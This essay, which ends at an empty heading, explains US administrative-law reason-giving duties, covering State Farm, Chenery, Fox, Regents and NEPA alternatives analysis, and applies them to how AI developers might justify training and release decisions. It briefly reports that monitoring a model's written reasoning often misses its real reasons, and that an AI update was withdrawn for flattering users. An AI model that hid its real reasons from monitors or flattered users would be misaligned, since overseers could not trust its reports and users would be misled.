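# Legal Duties to Give Reasons as a Model for Justifying AI Deployment

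## What is a legal duty to give reasons, and whose decisions does it cover?

A legal duty to give reasons requires a decision-maker to explain its decisions in a form that others can check. Government bodies in many countries have this duty. In the United States, it comes largely from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946.

In 1981 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the regulator had not adequately explained the change and had to reconsider. A company that trains a powerful AI model and releases it to millions of people generally does not have to explain that decision to a court. California and New York have passed transparency laws for the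 largest developers, but neither law lets courts review release decisions in a comparable way.

### Which bodies the Act binds

An agency, in the ordinary sense, is a government body that makes rules or decides cases under powers given by a legislature. The National Archives' copy of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) defines the term more widely, as "each authority of the Government of the United States", with listed exceptions. These include Congress, the federal courts, the governments of the territories, courts martial and military commanders in the field in wartime. The Act's separate definition of a "person" covers corporations.

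The Administrative Procedure Act's definition of an agency does not mention the President, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Act does not cover the President's own actions. Courts may still review those actions under the Constitution. Agencies that carry out a President's orders generally remain subject to the Act.

The main obstacle to applying this body of law to AI releases is that the APA binds agencies, not companies or the President. Covering companies would take new legislation, which would face legal difficulties. Under the APA, an AI company that loses a licence or is sanctioned by an agency can go to court and demand the agency's reasons, but members of the public who object to the company's own decisions have no matching right.

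### How an agency makes a rule

Most of the public explanation that agencies produce comes from rulemaking, for which the APA sets a short procedure. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the proposed rule and give either its terms or a description of the issues. Interested people may then send in data, views and arguments. The agency can hold an oral hearing but usually does not have to. After considering the comments, it publishes the final rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, in the words of the National Archives text. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

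An agency must go through the same steps to amend or repeal a rule, which is why the road-safety regulator took comments before it dropped the seatbelt requirement. Anyone with an interest in the matter may also petition an agency to start the process. The statement that accompanies a major rule can run to hundreds of pages, although the words "concise" and "general" suggest a paragraph or two. It runs that long mostly because courts have come to expect answers to serious objections.

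Several kinds of decision escape notice and comment altogether:

- military and foreign affairs functions;
- matters of agency personnel, loans, grants, benefits and contracts;
- interpretative rules, general statements of policy and rules of internal procedure;
- cases where the agency finds good cause to skip the procedure because it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

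An agency that relies on good cause must still state that finding, with brief reasons, in the rule. The exception for contracts is directly relevant to AI because an agency that buys access to a model is making a contract. This part of the APA does not require the agency to publish its purchasing policies, though other statutes may.

Courts can still review agency decisions that are exempt from the comment procedure. The Act's judicial review provisions apply to "agency action", which includes orders, licences, sanctions, refusals and failures to act as well as rules.

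### What a court does on review

Section 706 of the Act, which governs judicial review, does not expressly require agencies to give reasons. It directs a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in ...". Judges inferred the duty to explain from those words. A court can hardly tell whether an agency acted arbitrarily without knowing why it acted.

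Courts normally review an agency's action only once it is final. They consider preliminary steps only when they review the final action. While a case is pending, a court can postpone a rule's effective date to prevent irreparable injury.

The court then works from the administrative record, which is the evidence and documents the agency had when it made its decision. This is like an appeal, in which the higher court reads the trial file and hears no new witnesses. So an agency that failed to study a problem before deciding cannot commission a study for the lawsuit.

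Judges also may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, so an agency can lawfully choose an option that the judges think is second best. If the agency gave no adequate reason, White wrote, the court cannot supply one, though it will uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" when it can follow the agency's reasoning.

When an agency loses in court, the court usually sends the decision back, which lawyers call remand. The agency must then reach a decision it can defend, but this can be the same decision as before. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court returned a ruling on a company reorganisation to the Securities and Exchange Commission because the grounds the commission had given did not support it. The commission reached the same result on different grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

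Vacatur is the stronger consequence, because it cancels the decision in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service, in *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), contrasted it with an injunction, which orders particular parties to do or not do something. Vacatur strips the decision itself of legal force. On the traditional view it does so for everyone, whether the decision is a permit for one landowner or a student-loan rule for millions of borrowers. To obtain vacatur, a challenger need only prove that the decision was unlawful, whereas an injunction also requires proof of a harm that no other remedy would cure.

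Courts commonly vacate a flawed agency decision and remand it to the agency. A federal appeals court did both in October 2026 in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026), cancelling a figure that set how much telephone companies had to pay into a subsidy fund. The fault was a lack of statutory authority, but the remedy has the same form when the fault is poor reasoning. In limited circumstances, courts remand without vacating, which leaves the flawed decision in force while the agency tries again.

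The reach of vacatur is now in dispute. Since 2018 the Justice Department has officially maintained that a court may set a rule aside only for the parties who sued. Chief Justice John Roberts called that position "fairly radical" at a 2022 hearing, but in 2025 the Court restricted nationwide injunctions on related grounds. In October 2026 the Trump administration asked the Court to decide whether the APA authorises universal vacatur at all and, if so, when (Supreme Court Report, *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association*, 2026). Reuters' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges again* (2026) treated the appeal as a bid to narrow judges' power over federal agencies.

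If the government wins, an agency could keep applying a badly explained rule to everyone who had not sued. The Congressional Research Service describes a further problem, raised by Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Some people, such as fishermen who object to lax limits on wastewater, sue because a regulation is too weak. An order that covers only the parties would not help them, because the agency does not regulate them. People worried about the risks of somebody else's AI model are in the same position.

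### Why the law asks for reasons

In *Giving Reasons*, an influential 1995 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer started from the logical point that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a developer holds back a model and explains that it gives untrained people substantial help in making a pathogen. That explanation also applies to the developer's next model if it gives the same help, so if the developer releases the next model anyway, they must either find a relevant difference or admit to a change of mind.

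In Schauer's account, someone who gives a reason therefore commits to treating similar cases alike. A strong enough consideration can override this commitment, but outsiders can hold the giver to it. An announcement without a reason ("we have decided to delay the release") creates no such commitment.

Committing to a reason is risky because the giver cannot foresee every case it will cover. Schauer used this to explain why legal decision-makers often give no reasons. Juries return verdicts without explanation, and the Supreme Court turns down most appeals in a single line. The risk also gives decision-makers a motive to be vague. A developer that justifies a release by saying it "took safety seriously" has committed itself to almost nothing, so a duty to give reasons achieves little unless somebody can reject reasons that vague.

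Another argument concerns expertise. Legislatures create agencies partly because they lack the knowledge to decide technical questions themselves, and the judges who review the agencies usually lack it too. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, described two resulting problems. The overseers know less than the agency, and the agency may drift from its public purpose because of internal pressures or capture by the industry it regulates. Courts respond by checking what they can. A judge who does not know whether the safe level of a chemical is five or ten parts per billion can still see that the agency ignored the largest study in its own file, or gave one explanation in the rule and another in court.

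Such a check catches omissions and contradictions far better than it catches honest, well-documented mistakes. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) therefore claimed only that giving reasons can partly make up for the public's limited ability to watch its agents at work. They also valued reasons as a mark of respect for the people a decision affects.

Both papers apply the argument to AI systems rather than to the companies that build them. Caputo considered AI that helps make governance decisions, for example by proposing the capability level at which a developer must run its full set of safety tests. An AI that had to state its reasons and follow a set procedure would be easier to oversee, and a human could keep the final say. Caputo called the analysis preliminary and acknowledged many areas where administrative law fits AI governance badly.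 Kolt and colleagues suggested that similar institutions could constrain AI systems that people cannot fully understand. They also warned that current techniques for identifying a model's reasons, such as monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers, often miss its real reasons.

Applying the argument to a company's release decision is a further step, but in some ways an easier one, because employees make the decision and leave memos, test results and minutes that could serve as a record. Kolt and colleagues also count corporations and trustees among the actors whom the law already governs partly through reasons, so the idea is not new to private bodies. It is harder to decide what to measure the reasons against. A court reviewing an agency can turn to the statute in which Congress set out the agency's purpose. A company chooses its own purposes, and by that standard it is rational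 to explain a release by saying that it would earn money.

### Which AI decisions are at issue

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make the decisions that matter most. These include more than the release of a model, which is the most visible.

- **Starting a large training run.** Developers scale their models by training with more computing power, more data or more automated research. At this point nobody knows exactly what the new model will be able to do, so any reasons have to rest on forecasts.
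- **Internal use.** Staff put a finished model to work inside the company, perhaps on writing code or running experiments, often before outsiders know that it exists.
- **Limited release.** The developer opens the model to selected customers or testers, or puts out a weaker version first. OpenAI did the latter in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published a small version in February, citing fears of misuse, and the full model in November.
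- **Public release.** Anyone may use the model through an app or a paid connection. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and cannot recall them afterwards.
- **Later changes.** Developers update models, loosen or tighten safeguards and withdraw versions. In April 2025 OpenAI pulled an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users excessively.

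All except the training run count as deployment, which means making a model available for use by the public, by selected customers or within the company.

The Administrative Procedure Act's rule that courts wait for final agency action would need thought before anyone applied it to AI developers' decisions. A law that copied the rule and treated public release as the final act would leave training and internal use unexplained until release, or permanently if the developer never released the model. An agency's preliminary steps mostly produce drafts and studies, while a developer's produce a working system that its staff may already be using.

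The other is the treatment of reversals, which looks more promising as a model for AI. The Supreme Court held in the seatbelt case that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for abandoning a rule, not just for adopting one. By the same logic, a developer that justified a release by pointing to a particular safeguard would have to give a new explanation when it switched that safeguard off.

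## What must an agency show to tie its decision to the evidence?

An agency must explain how the facts it found support the choice it made. Courts call this link a "rational connection." The phrase comes from a 1962 trucking case, but most lawyers learn it from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (*State Farm*, 1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case about seatbelts. Courts still apply its test. Other Supreme Court decisions settle which documents a judge may read, which reasons count, and what an agency must show when it changes its position.

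### The passive restraint rule and its repeal

The Department of Transportation first required seatbelts in all new cars in 1967, in a regulation called Standard 208. Too few people wore them, so officials looked for passive restraints, devices that would protect people who took no action. These included airbags, which inflate when a sensor detects a crash, and automatic seatbelts, which attach to the door and close around the passenger when it shuts. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, the department imposed a passive restraint requirement, amended it, withdrew it and imposed it again.

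The version that reached the Court, from 1977, would have covered large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984, and manufacturers could choose either device. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs the standards for the department, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In July 1980 it reported that experience with thousands of equipped cars had confirmed its benefit estimates.

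In February 1981, a month after a new administration took office, Transportation Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rule, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. The agency cancelled the requirement later that year.

The agency still thought the devices worked, but manufacturers had changed their plans. In 1977 officials had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 manufacturers intended to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them that way permanently. The agency concluded that it could no longer reliably predict a significant rise in belt use, and that imposing about $1 billion in costs for such an uncertain gain would be unreasonable. It also feared that drivers who paid for useless belts would turn against safety regulation in general.

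This was a serious argument because the facts had changed and the agency had revised its forecast to match. State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of insurers challenged the repeal, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in 1982. The Supreme Court took the case that November.

### Four ways to fail the test

Justice Byron White, who wrote for the Court, described the review as narrow. The agency must still examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. A rule will normally fail, White wrote, if the agency:

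- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence it had; or
- reached a result so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

Of these faults, implausibility comes closest to a judgment on the decision itself, and White set that bar high.

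The Court rejected three other standards. The department had suggested that its rules needed only the minimal rationality that courts require of a statute. White answered that courts presume Congress's laws are constitutional, but presume only that an agency followed proper procedure. The car manufacturers wanted the Court to review the repeal of a rule as lightly as a refusal to make one. White disagreed because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier view of the right course. The appeals court had set too strict a standard, demanding "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" because Congress seemed to favour passive restraints. White held that Congress's later reactions to a rule do not change the standard.

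An agency that loosens a rule faces the same test as one that tightens it. White accepted that a repeal may be easier to justify, because it may impose lower costs.

### What the agency had left out

All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. If people will detach automatic belts, the agency has a reason to stop manufacturers from using those belts to satisfy the rule, but that alone is no reason to drop a rule that airbags could also satisfy. In 1981 the agency had repeated that airbag technology was sound and effective, yet its statement cancelling the rule never discussed requiring airbags alone. White wrote that an agency need not examine every option anyone could imagine, but that the airbag was already part of the rule the agency was abolishing.

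The Court split five to four on automatic belts. The best evidence came from drivers who already had them. In Volkswagen Rabbits, 84% of drivers with automatic belts used them, compared with 34% of those with manual belts. In General Motors Chevettes from 1978 and 1979, the figures were 72% and 34%. The agency declined to generalise from these numbers because the cars had an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the belt was connected, and because the people who bought them were not typical drivers. General Motors had dropped the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, and the figures were still 70% and 31%, but the Court left the agency free to discount the studies. White called this exactly the kind of question on which judges should hesitate most to intrude.

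The majority found a different gap in the agency's reasoning. The agency had reasoned that a driver must act to reconnect a detached automatic belt, just as with fastening a manual one. But a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until somebody detaches it again. The agency's own surveys had found that many people didn't wear belts because they forgot or found them inconvenient. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time, and there was reason to think these people would wear automatic belts more often. White left that question to the agency, which had to apply its expertise to it.

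The agency had also dismissed the continuous belt, which spools out to let a passenger escape but does not detach. It had grouped that design with the ignition interlock as a feature that forces people to use their belts, and it worried that the public would fear being trapped. Yet in 1978 it had approved a continuous belt from General Motors after concluding that people could get out. White wrote that the agency was entitled to change its view but had to explain why.

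Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices in the minority, agreed that the agency still owed an adequate explanation of its decision on airbags and continuous belts. He disagreed with the majority only on detachable belts. The agency had accepted that these would probably increase seat belt use a little, but had judged the increase too small to justify the cost. Rehnquist wrote that this explanation was "by no means a model" but was enough.

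Rehnquist then noted that the agency's new view seemed to result from the election of a President from another party, and he saw nothing wrong with that. A new administration may give more weight to public resistance or uncertainty than the last one did, and may reassess costs and benefits on the same record, as long as it stays within the limits Congress set. On this view, a change of values can move an agency from one reasonable conclusion to another, but it cannot make up for the agency's failure to discuss airbags. Rehnquist could therefore hold this view and still vote against the agency on that issue.

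When the case went back, the agency issued a new Standard 208 in 1984 instead of repeating the repeal. According to a later court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, the standard required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986.

### How courts treat uncertainty

The manufacturers had argued that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule will work is reason enough to repeal it. White accepted that data often fail to settle a question, and that an agency may then act on its judgment, even without direct evidence for its conclusion. But the agency may not simply recite "substantial uncertainty" as its reason. It must explain the evidence it has and connect that evidence to its choice. Generally, it must also justify acting before looking for more evidence.

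That last requirement is milder than the appeals court's, which held the agency responsible for the missing evidence. The appeals court saw no evidence that belt use would fail to rise by 13 percentage points, the increase at which the rule would pay for itself. It held that the repeal could stand only if the agency's refusal to seek more evidence was well justified. The Supreme Court asked for an explanation without presuming the answer. White also noted in a footnote that the agency could have suspended the rule while it studied an airbag requirement. An agency has more to explain if it acts without further study when waiting would do little harm.

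How much evidence a court expects depends on how hard the evidence is to get. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), broadcasters complained that the Federal Communications Commission had no data showing that a single swearword on television harms children. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that nobody could run a multiyear controlled study that deliberately exposed some children to indecent broadcasts and shielded others. He contrasted this with the seatbelt case, where the agency could readily have obtained the data. The Commission could rely on the ordinary observation that children copy what they see.

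Both kinds of gap occur in decisions about AI models. A developer that is unsure whether a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen can usually run more tests, though this delays the release. If it released the model without them, then under the reasoning in *State Farm* it would have to explain why it did not wait. No test before release can show how millions of people will use a model over several years, so a decision-maker could reasonably go ahead on a forecast if it explained the basis for the forecast. Courts defer to agencies most when the prediction is scientific.

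### Only the reasons given at the time count

In the seatbelt case, the manufacturers' lawyers argued to the Court against an airbag requirement, citing the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. White refused to weigh these points because the agency had not made them. Lawyers call such arguments after-the-fact justifications, and the rule against them comes from the two *Chenery* decisions of 1943 and 1947, about the company reorganisation mentioned earlier.

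The Chenery family helped to run a utility holding company that needed the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval for its reorganisation plans. During the commission's review, the managers bought preferred shares in the company, which would have become ordinary shares in its successor. The commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert the shares and ruled that the company should buy them back at cost plus interest. It based the ruling on principles that judges had developed about the duties of company managers. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The commission's lawyers argued that its experience of reorganisations supported the same result, but the Court rejected this argument because the commission had not relied on that experience when it ruled. The commission did rely on it when it ruled again, and the Court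 upheld the same result in 1947 for that reason.

Although the managers lost either way, the Court's rule mattered because it kept the choice with the commission, where Congress had placed it. A judge who upheld the order on a ground that the commission had never considered would be making the choice instead. The rule also affects agencies in practice, because staff know that a good argument will not help in court unless it appears in the explanation that the agency gives at the time.

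A court also needs to know what evidence the agency had when it made its decision. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), local residents and conservation groups tried to stop a six-lane motorway through a 342-acre park in Memphis. The road would have destroyed 26 acres and cut off the zoo from the rest of the park. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a road through a park unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the damage. The Secretary approved the route in 1968 and the design in 1969, without explaining either time why other routes were unsuitable.

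When the opponents sued, the government submitted sworn statements written for the lawsuit to show that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that it was sound. The lower courts accepted them, but the Supreme Court did not and sent the case back for review on the full administrative record. Justice Thurgood Marshall described this review as "thorough, probing, in-depth", but added that the final standard of review was narrow.

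Marshall's opinion did not require the Secretary to have made formal findings, because no statute called for them. If the record alone did not explain the decision, the trial court could ask the officials to testify, or accept a new written explanation and read it critically. Where officials did record their findings at the time, however, a court may question them about their thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. An official who writes down the reasons when deciding therefore gains some protection from having to testify later.

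Justice Hugo Black thought the Court had been too gentle. He found nothing in the file to show that the Secretary had tried to comply with the law, and would have sent the whole matter back to him for a proper hearing. His objection exposes a weakness in any duty that depends on a record, because a reviewer has little to test a decision against if the organisation kept few notes. The Court's solution was to let the reviewing court question the people involved, which works only if someone has the power to make them answer.

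### When an agency changes its mind

*State Farm* required an agency to give a reasoned analysis when it changes course, but did not say how full that analysis must be. The *Fox* case settled most of that question. For years the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, had tolerated a single swearword on air if the speaker used it as an expletive and not to describe sex or excretion. In 2004 it announced that one use could be enough to break the ban on indecency. Under this new policy it condemned two live award shows on the Fox network, at which the singer Cher and the television personality Nicole Richie had sworn, but it imposed no fine.

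The appeals court in New York set the order aside. It expected an agency that reverses itself to show why its original reasons no longer hold and why the new rule serves the statute at least as well as the old one. The Supreme Court rejected that demand by five votes to four. Scalia wrote that an agency must show it knows it is changing position and must have good reasons for a new policy that the statute permits, but need not persuade a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones.

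An agency must say more in two situations:

- its new policy rests on findings of fact that contradict the findings behind the old one;
- people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

The Commission easily passed this test. It had said openly that its earlier rulings were "no longer good law". It had also explained that a word's power to offend comes from its sexual meaning, that an exemption would encourage more swearing, and that broadcasters could now bleep words out more cheaply.

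Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, read the duty a little more strictly. He wrote that an agency cannot ignore inconvenient facts it found in the past. He also agreed with the dissenting Justice Stephen Breyer that an agency reversing an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects the considerations behind that determination. Kennedy and the four dissenters made up five votes for this point. Kennedy still sided with the Commission because its old policy had rested on its reading of a 1978 Supreme Court decision rather than on findings of fact.

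How much a developer must explain when it reverses a decision would likewise depend on the evidence behind that decision. Suppose a company blocks a model from answering certain laboratory questions because its tests showed the answers helped novices make a toxin. If it later lifted the block, a reviewer following *Fox* would expect it to explain how it now interprets those tests. A company that relaxed its rules on swearing would have far less to explain.

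The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent full treatment of the subject is *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Under a 2009 law, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new tobacco products, and the FDA must refuse unless the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". After the FDA extended this regime to e-cigarettes, more than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. In 2021 the FDA turned down two of these companies, which made liquids with flavours such as Killer Kustard Blueberry, saying that they had offered no randomised trial, long-term study or similarly robust evidence that their flavours benefited adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did.

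The companies complained that the FDA's denials did not follow its own guidance. An appeals court agreed, calling the denials a surprise switch. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with most of that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito asked whether the agency had changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it had shown awareness of the change and given good reasons for it. After a close reading, he found no real inconsistency between the guidance and the denials on the kind of science required, the comparison with tobacco flavours or the type of device. He conceded that companies might have come away from the guidance expecting an easier standard.

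This makes vague guidance safer for an agency than clear guidance, because there is less to contradict. The companies also could not claim reliance, because theirs were among the first applications the FDA decided under the new regime. Alito contrasted them with an earlier case in which an industry had relied on a policy for decades. The Court left open whether the doctrine covers nonbinding guidance, because both sides had assumed that it does. A developer's published safety framework resembles nonbinding guidance, since the developer usually writes it voluntarily and can revise it.

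The FDA did not deny changing course on one issue. It had told applicants that their marketing plans, which described how they would keep products away from children, would be critical to its review. It then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to read them. In court it argued that the mistake was harmless because it had since read very similar plans from other companies and refused those companies too.

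That argument conflicts with *Chenery*, under which a court sends a flawed decision back even when the agency would probably decide the same way again. But it has some support in the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to consider whether an error did any harm. The appeals court had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have forced the agency to the same result. Alito called that too strict, since sending a case back is pointless when the error clearly had no bearing on the decision. He also doubted the FDA's broader version and returned the question to the appeals court without fully answering it. For now, an agency that promises to consider something and then skips it cannot count on a court to uphold its decision on the ground that the result would have been the same.

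### When the stated reason is not the real one

All of these rules assume that the agency's stated reason for acting is its real one. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts expected the question to lead many immigrants to avoid the census, and WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* put the predicted undercount at about 6.5 million people. States and advocacy groups sued.

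*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is unusual because Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census would have passed the ordinary test. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court found his choice reasonable on the evidence, even though the Census Bureau had advised against it. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's (2019) summary, the decision still failed because the stated reason was contrived, even though it was reasonable and reasonably explained.

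The proof came from documents outside the file that the government first produced. The trial judge ordered the government to hand over more material, which added more than 12,000 pages to the record. The enlarged record showed that Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His staff approached other agencies for a request before the Justice Department agreed to make one. The Supreme Court thought that the judge had ordered the disclosure too early, but that the material eventually justified it. It treated the case as one of the rare exceptions that *Overton Park* had allowed for bad faith.

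Chief Justice John Roberts, joined on this point by the four liberal justices, wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions" and warned that judicial review would otherwise be an "empty ritual" (Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. With the census forms due at the printer, the Justice Department announced on 2 July that the census would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

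Justice Alito objected that federal judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". His objection has some force, because most officials have several motives and a determined opponent can usually find an awkward email. Roberts responded with a narrow rule, under which an official may have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones, and a court will not set a decision aside merely because politics also played a part. Ross lost because he gave a single reason and the evidence showed that his department had gone looking for it. By the same standard, a company that released a model because it was safe enough and also because a rival was about to launch would not be guilty of pretext. A company that set a launch date and then commissioned a safety finding to fit it would be, though proving this would require access to its emails.

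## Which alternatives must a decision-maker consider?

Any decision has too many alternatives for an agency to discuss them all. In the seatbelt case, the Supreme Court faulted the road-safety regulator for ignoring airbags, which its own rule already allowed. Courts now expect an agency to discuss an option mainly when it is part of the policy the agency is changing, when a statute requires it, or when an objector has proposed it in enough detail.

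### Options within the existing policy

In June 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme for people who had come to the United States as children and had no legal status. The department agreed not to deport those it accepted, for two years at a time, which lawyers call forbearance. They could also get work permits and qualify for some public benefits. About 700,000 people enrolled, according to *Supreme Court Decides Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary of the case that followed.

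The acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme in September 2017. The Attorney General had advised her that it was unlawful, relying on a court ruling against a similar programme for parents. That ruling was based mainly on the benefits. Duke had to accept the legal advice, but she could still have stopped the benefits and kept the protection from deportation. Her memorandum did not discuss that option.

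The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this made the decision arbitrary and capricious, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency need not consider every policy alternative. But forbearance was "within the ambit" of the existing policy and was its "centerpiece", according to the summary by Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. Duke had also failed to consider how far people had relied on the programme, for instance by starting degrees or buying homes. The department could still end DACA if it addressed both points.

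A new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, had already tried to fill the gap in 2018 with a second memorandum giving further reasons. Roberts declined to consider the new reasons because Nielsen had defended the 2017 decision instead of making a fresh one.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought the department had never had the power to create DACA and so needed no policy reasons for ending it. An official who finds that a programme is illegal should not have to weigh the merits of continuing it. But the Attorney General's reasoning covered only the benefits, so it did not rule out keeping the protection from deportation. In January 2025 a federal appeals court considering a later version of the programme made the same distinction, finding the work permits unlawful but treating the protection from deportation as separable.

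This rule is easiest to apply when a policy has parts that can stand alone. Suppose an AI developer protects a model with a filter on dangerous questions, identity checks for some customers, and usage limits. If the developer dropped all three because the filter was blocking harmless questions, a reviewer following *Regents* would ask why it had not kept the identity checks and usage limits. The rule is much less useful for the first release of a new kind of model, when there is no earlier policy that the developer could keep in part.

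### Options that objectors raise

An outsider can also put an option on the agency's agenda, but the U.S. Supreme Court set limits on this in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). Part of the case concerned a power company's planned nuclear plant in Midland, Michigan. A group of opponents known as Saginaw told the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, that it should have considered energy conservation, because the region might not need the plant if people used less electricity.

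The appeals court held that once a comment had drawn attention to an alternative, as this one had, the Commission had to investigate for itself whether the idea deserved detailed study and explain any decision to drop it. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, found that reasoning "not entirely unappealing" in the abstract but rejected it.

Rehnquist first limited the alternatives to feasible ones. Read literally, "energy conservation" covers an almost unlimited range of measures, and an agency cannot be at fault for omitting "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". He also considered what people knew at the time. Few officials took conservation seriously before the oil shortages of 1973, and federal guidelines first mentioned it more than a year after the Commission had finished its hearings on the plant. The range of alternatives an agency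 must explore therefore grows as they become better known. An option that was obscure when one AI model was released, such as giving only vetted researchers access to a dangerous capability, may be obvious by the time its successor is released.

The Court's remaining ground was Saginaw's own conduct. Objectors must take part in a way that tells the agency what they want and why. The Commission asked only for a showing strong enough to make reasonable people inquire further, which is less than a party needs to get a civil claim to trial. It repeatedly invited Saginaw to clarify its point, but Saginaw declined and offered no findings of its own. Rehnquist refused to let opponents make "cryptic and obscure reference" to a subject and then have the decision overturned because the agency had not pursued it.

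It is fair to expect people to argue for their alternatives if they have seen the proposal. Saginaw had a draft environmental statement to comment on and a hearing to attend. People outside an AI company usually learn of a release when it happens, and they have not seen the test results that would show which alternatives were practical. A rule that developers need only answer well-argued alternatives would therefore achieve little unless developers first published their plans. If they did not, they would have to identify the obvious options themselves.

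### Comparing a project with not building it

Congress sometimes requires a comparison of alternatives even if nobody asks for one. The main example is the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), or NEPA. Before a federal agency builds, funds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement, a report on the likely effects and the alternatives. NEPA therefore covers private projects that need federal money or a permit. The company behind such a project may draft the statement if the agency supervises the work, evaluates it independently and takes responsibility for the contents. Releasing an AI model requires no general federal permit, so NEPA gives nobody a similar way to demand alternatives.

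The statement must cover a "reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. One is the no-action alternative, which means leaving things as they are. It gives the reader a baseline, because the harm a railway would do is the difference between the valley with the railway and without it.

Since 2023 the Act has also required agencies to analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. For example, if nobody builds a wind farm, an old coal plant may run for longer. An AI developer makes a no-action argument when it says a delay would deprive hospitals of a useful tool. A proper comparison would also set out the harms that the delay would avoid.

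Legal Planet's *More Unforced Errors in the 2023 NEPA Amendments* (2024), a post by an environmental law teacher, pointed out that the amended National Environmental Policy Act has three slightly different provisions on alternatives. The number of options to study is also not fixed, as the First Circuit (1979), a federal appeals court, said in a dispute over whether regulators should have compared the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire with more locations.

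How an agency describes its purpose strongly affects which alternatives it must consider, because it can leave out options that do not serve that purpose. In 1997 another appeals court rejected a plan for a reservoir in southern Illinois because the Army Corps of Engineers had assumed that one source must supply two separate water users, and so had never studied supplying them from different places. A company that defined its purpose as "releasing the model to the public this month" would similarly exclude cautious alternatives before making any comparison.

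The Act also normally limits a statement to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, excluding citations and appendices. An agency has to do new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives and the cost and time are not unreasonable. This test is also practical for AI evaluations, where an experiment matters most when its result could change which option the decision-maker picks, for example by showing that a limited release would prevent most of the misuse expected from a full one.

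NEPA requires an agency to consider reasonable alternatives but does not require it to pick the one that is best for the environment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

### Deference after *Seven County*

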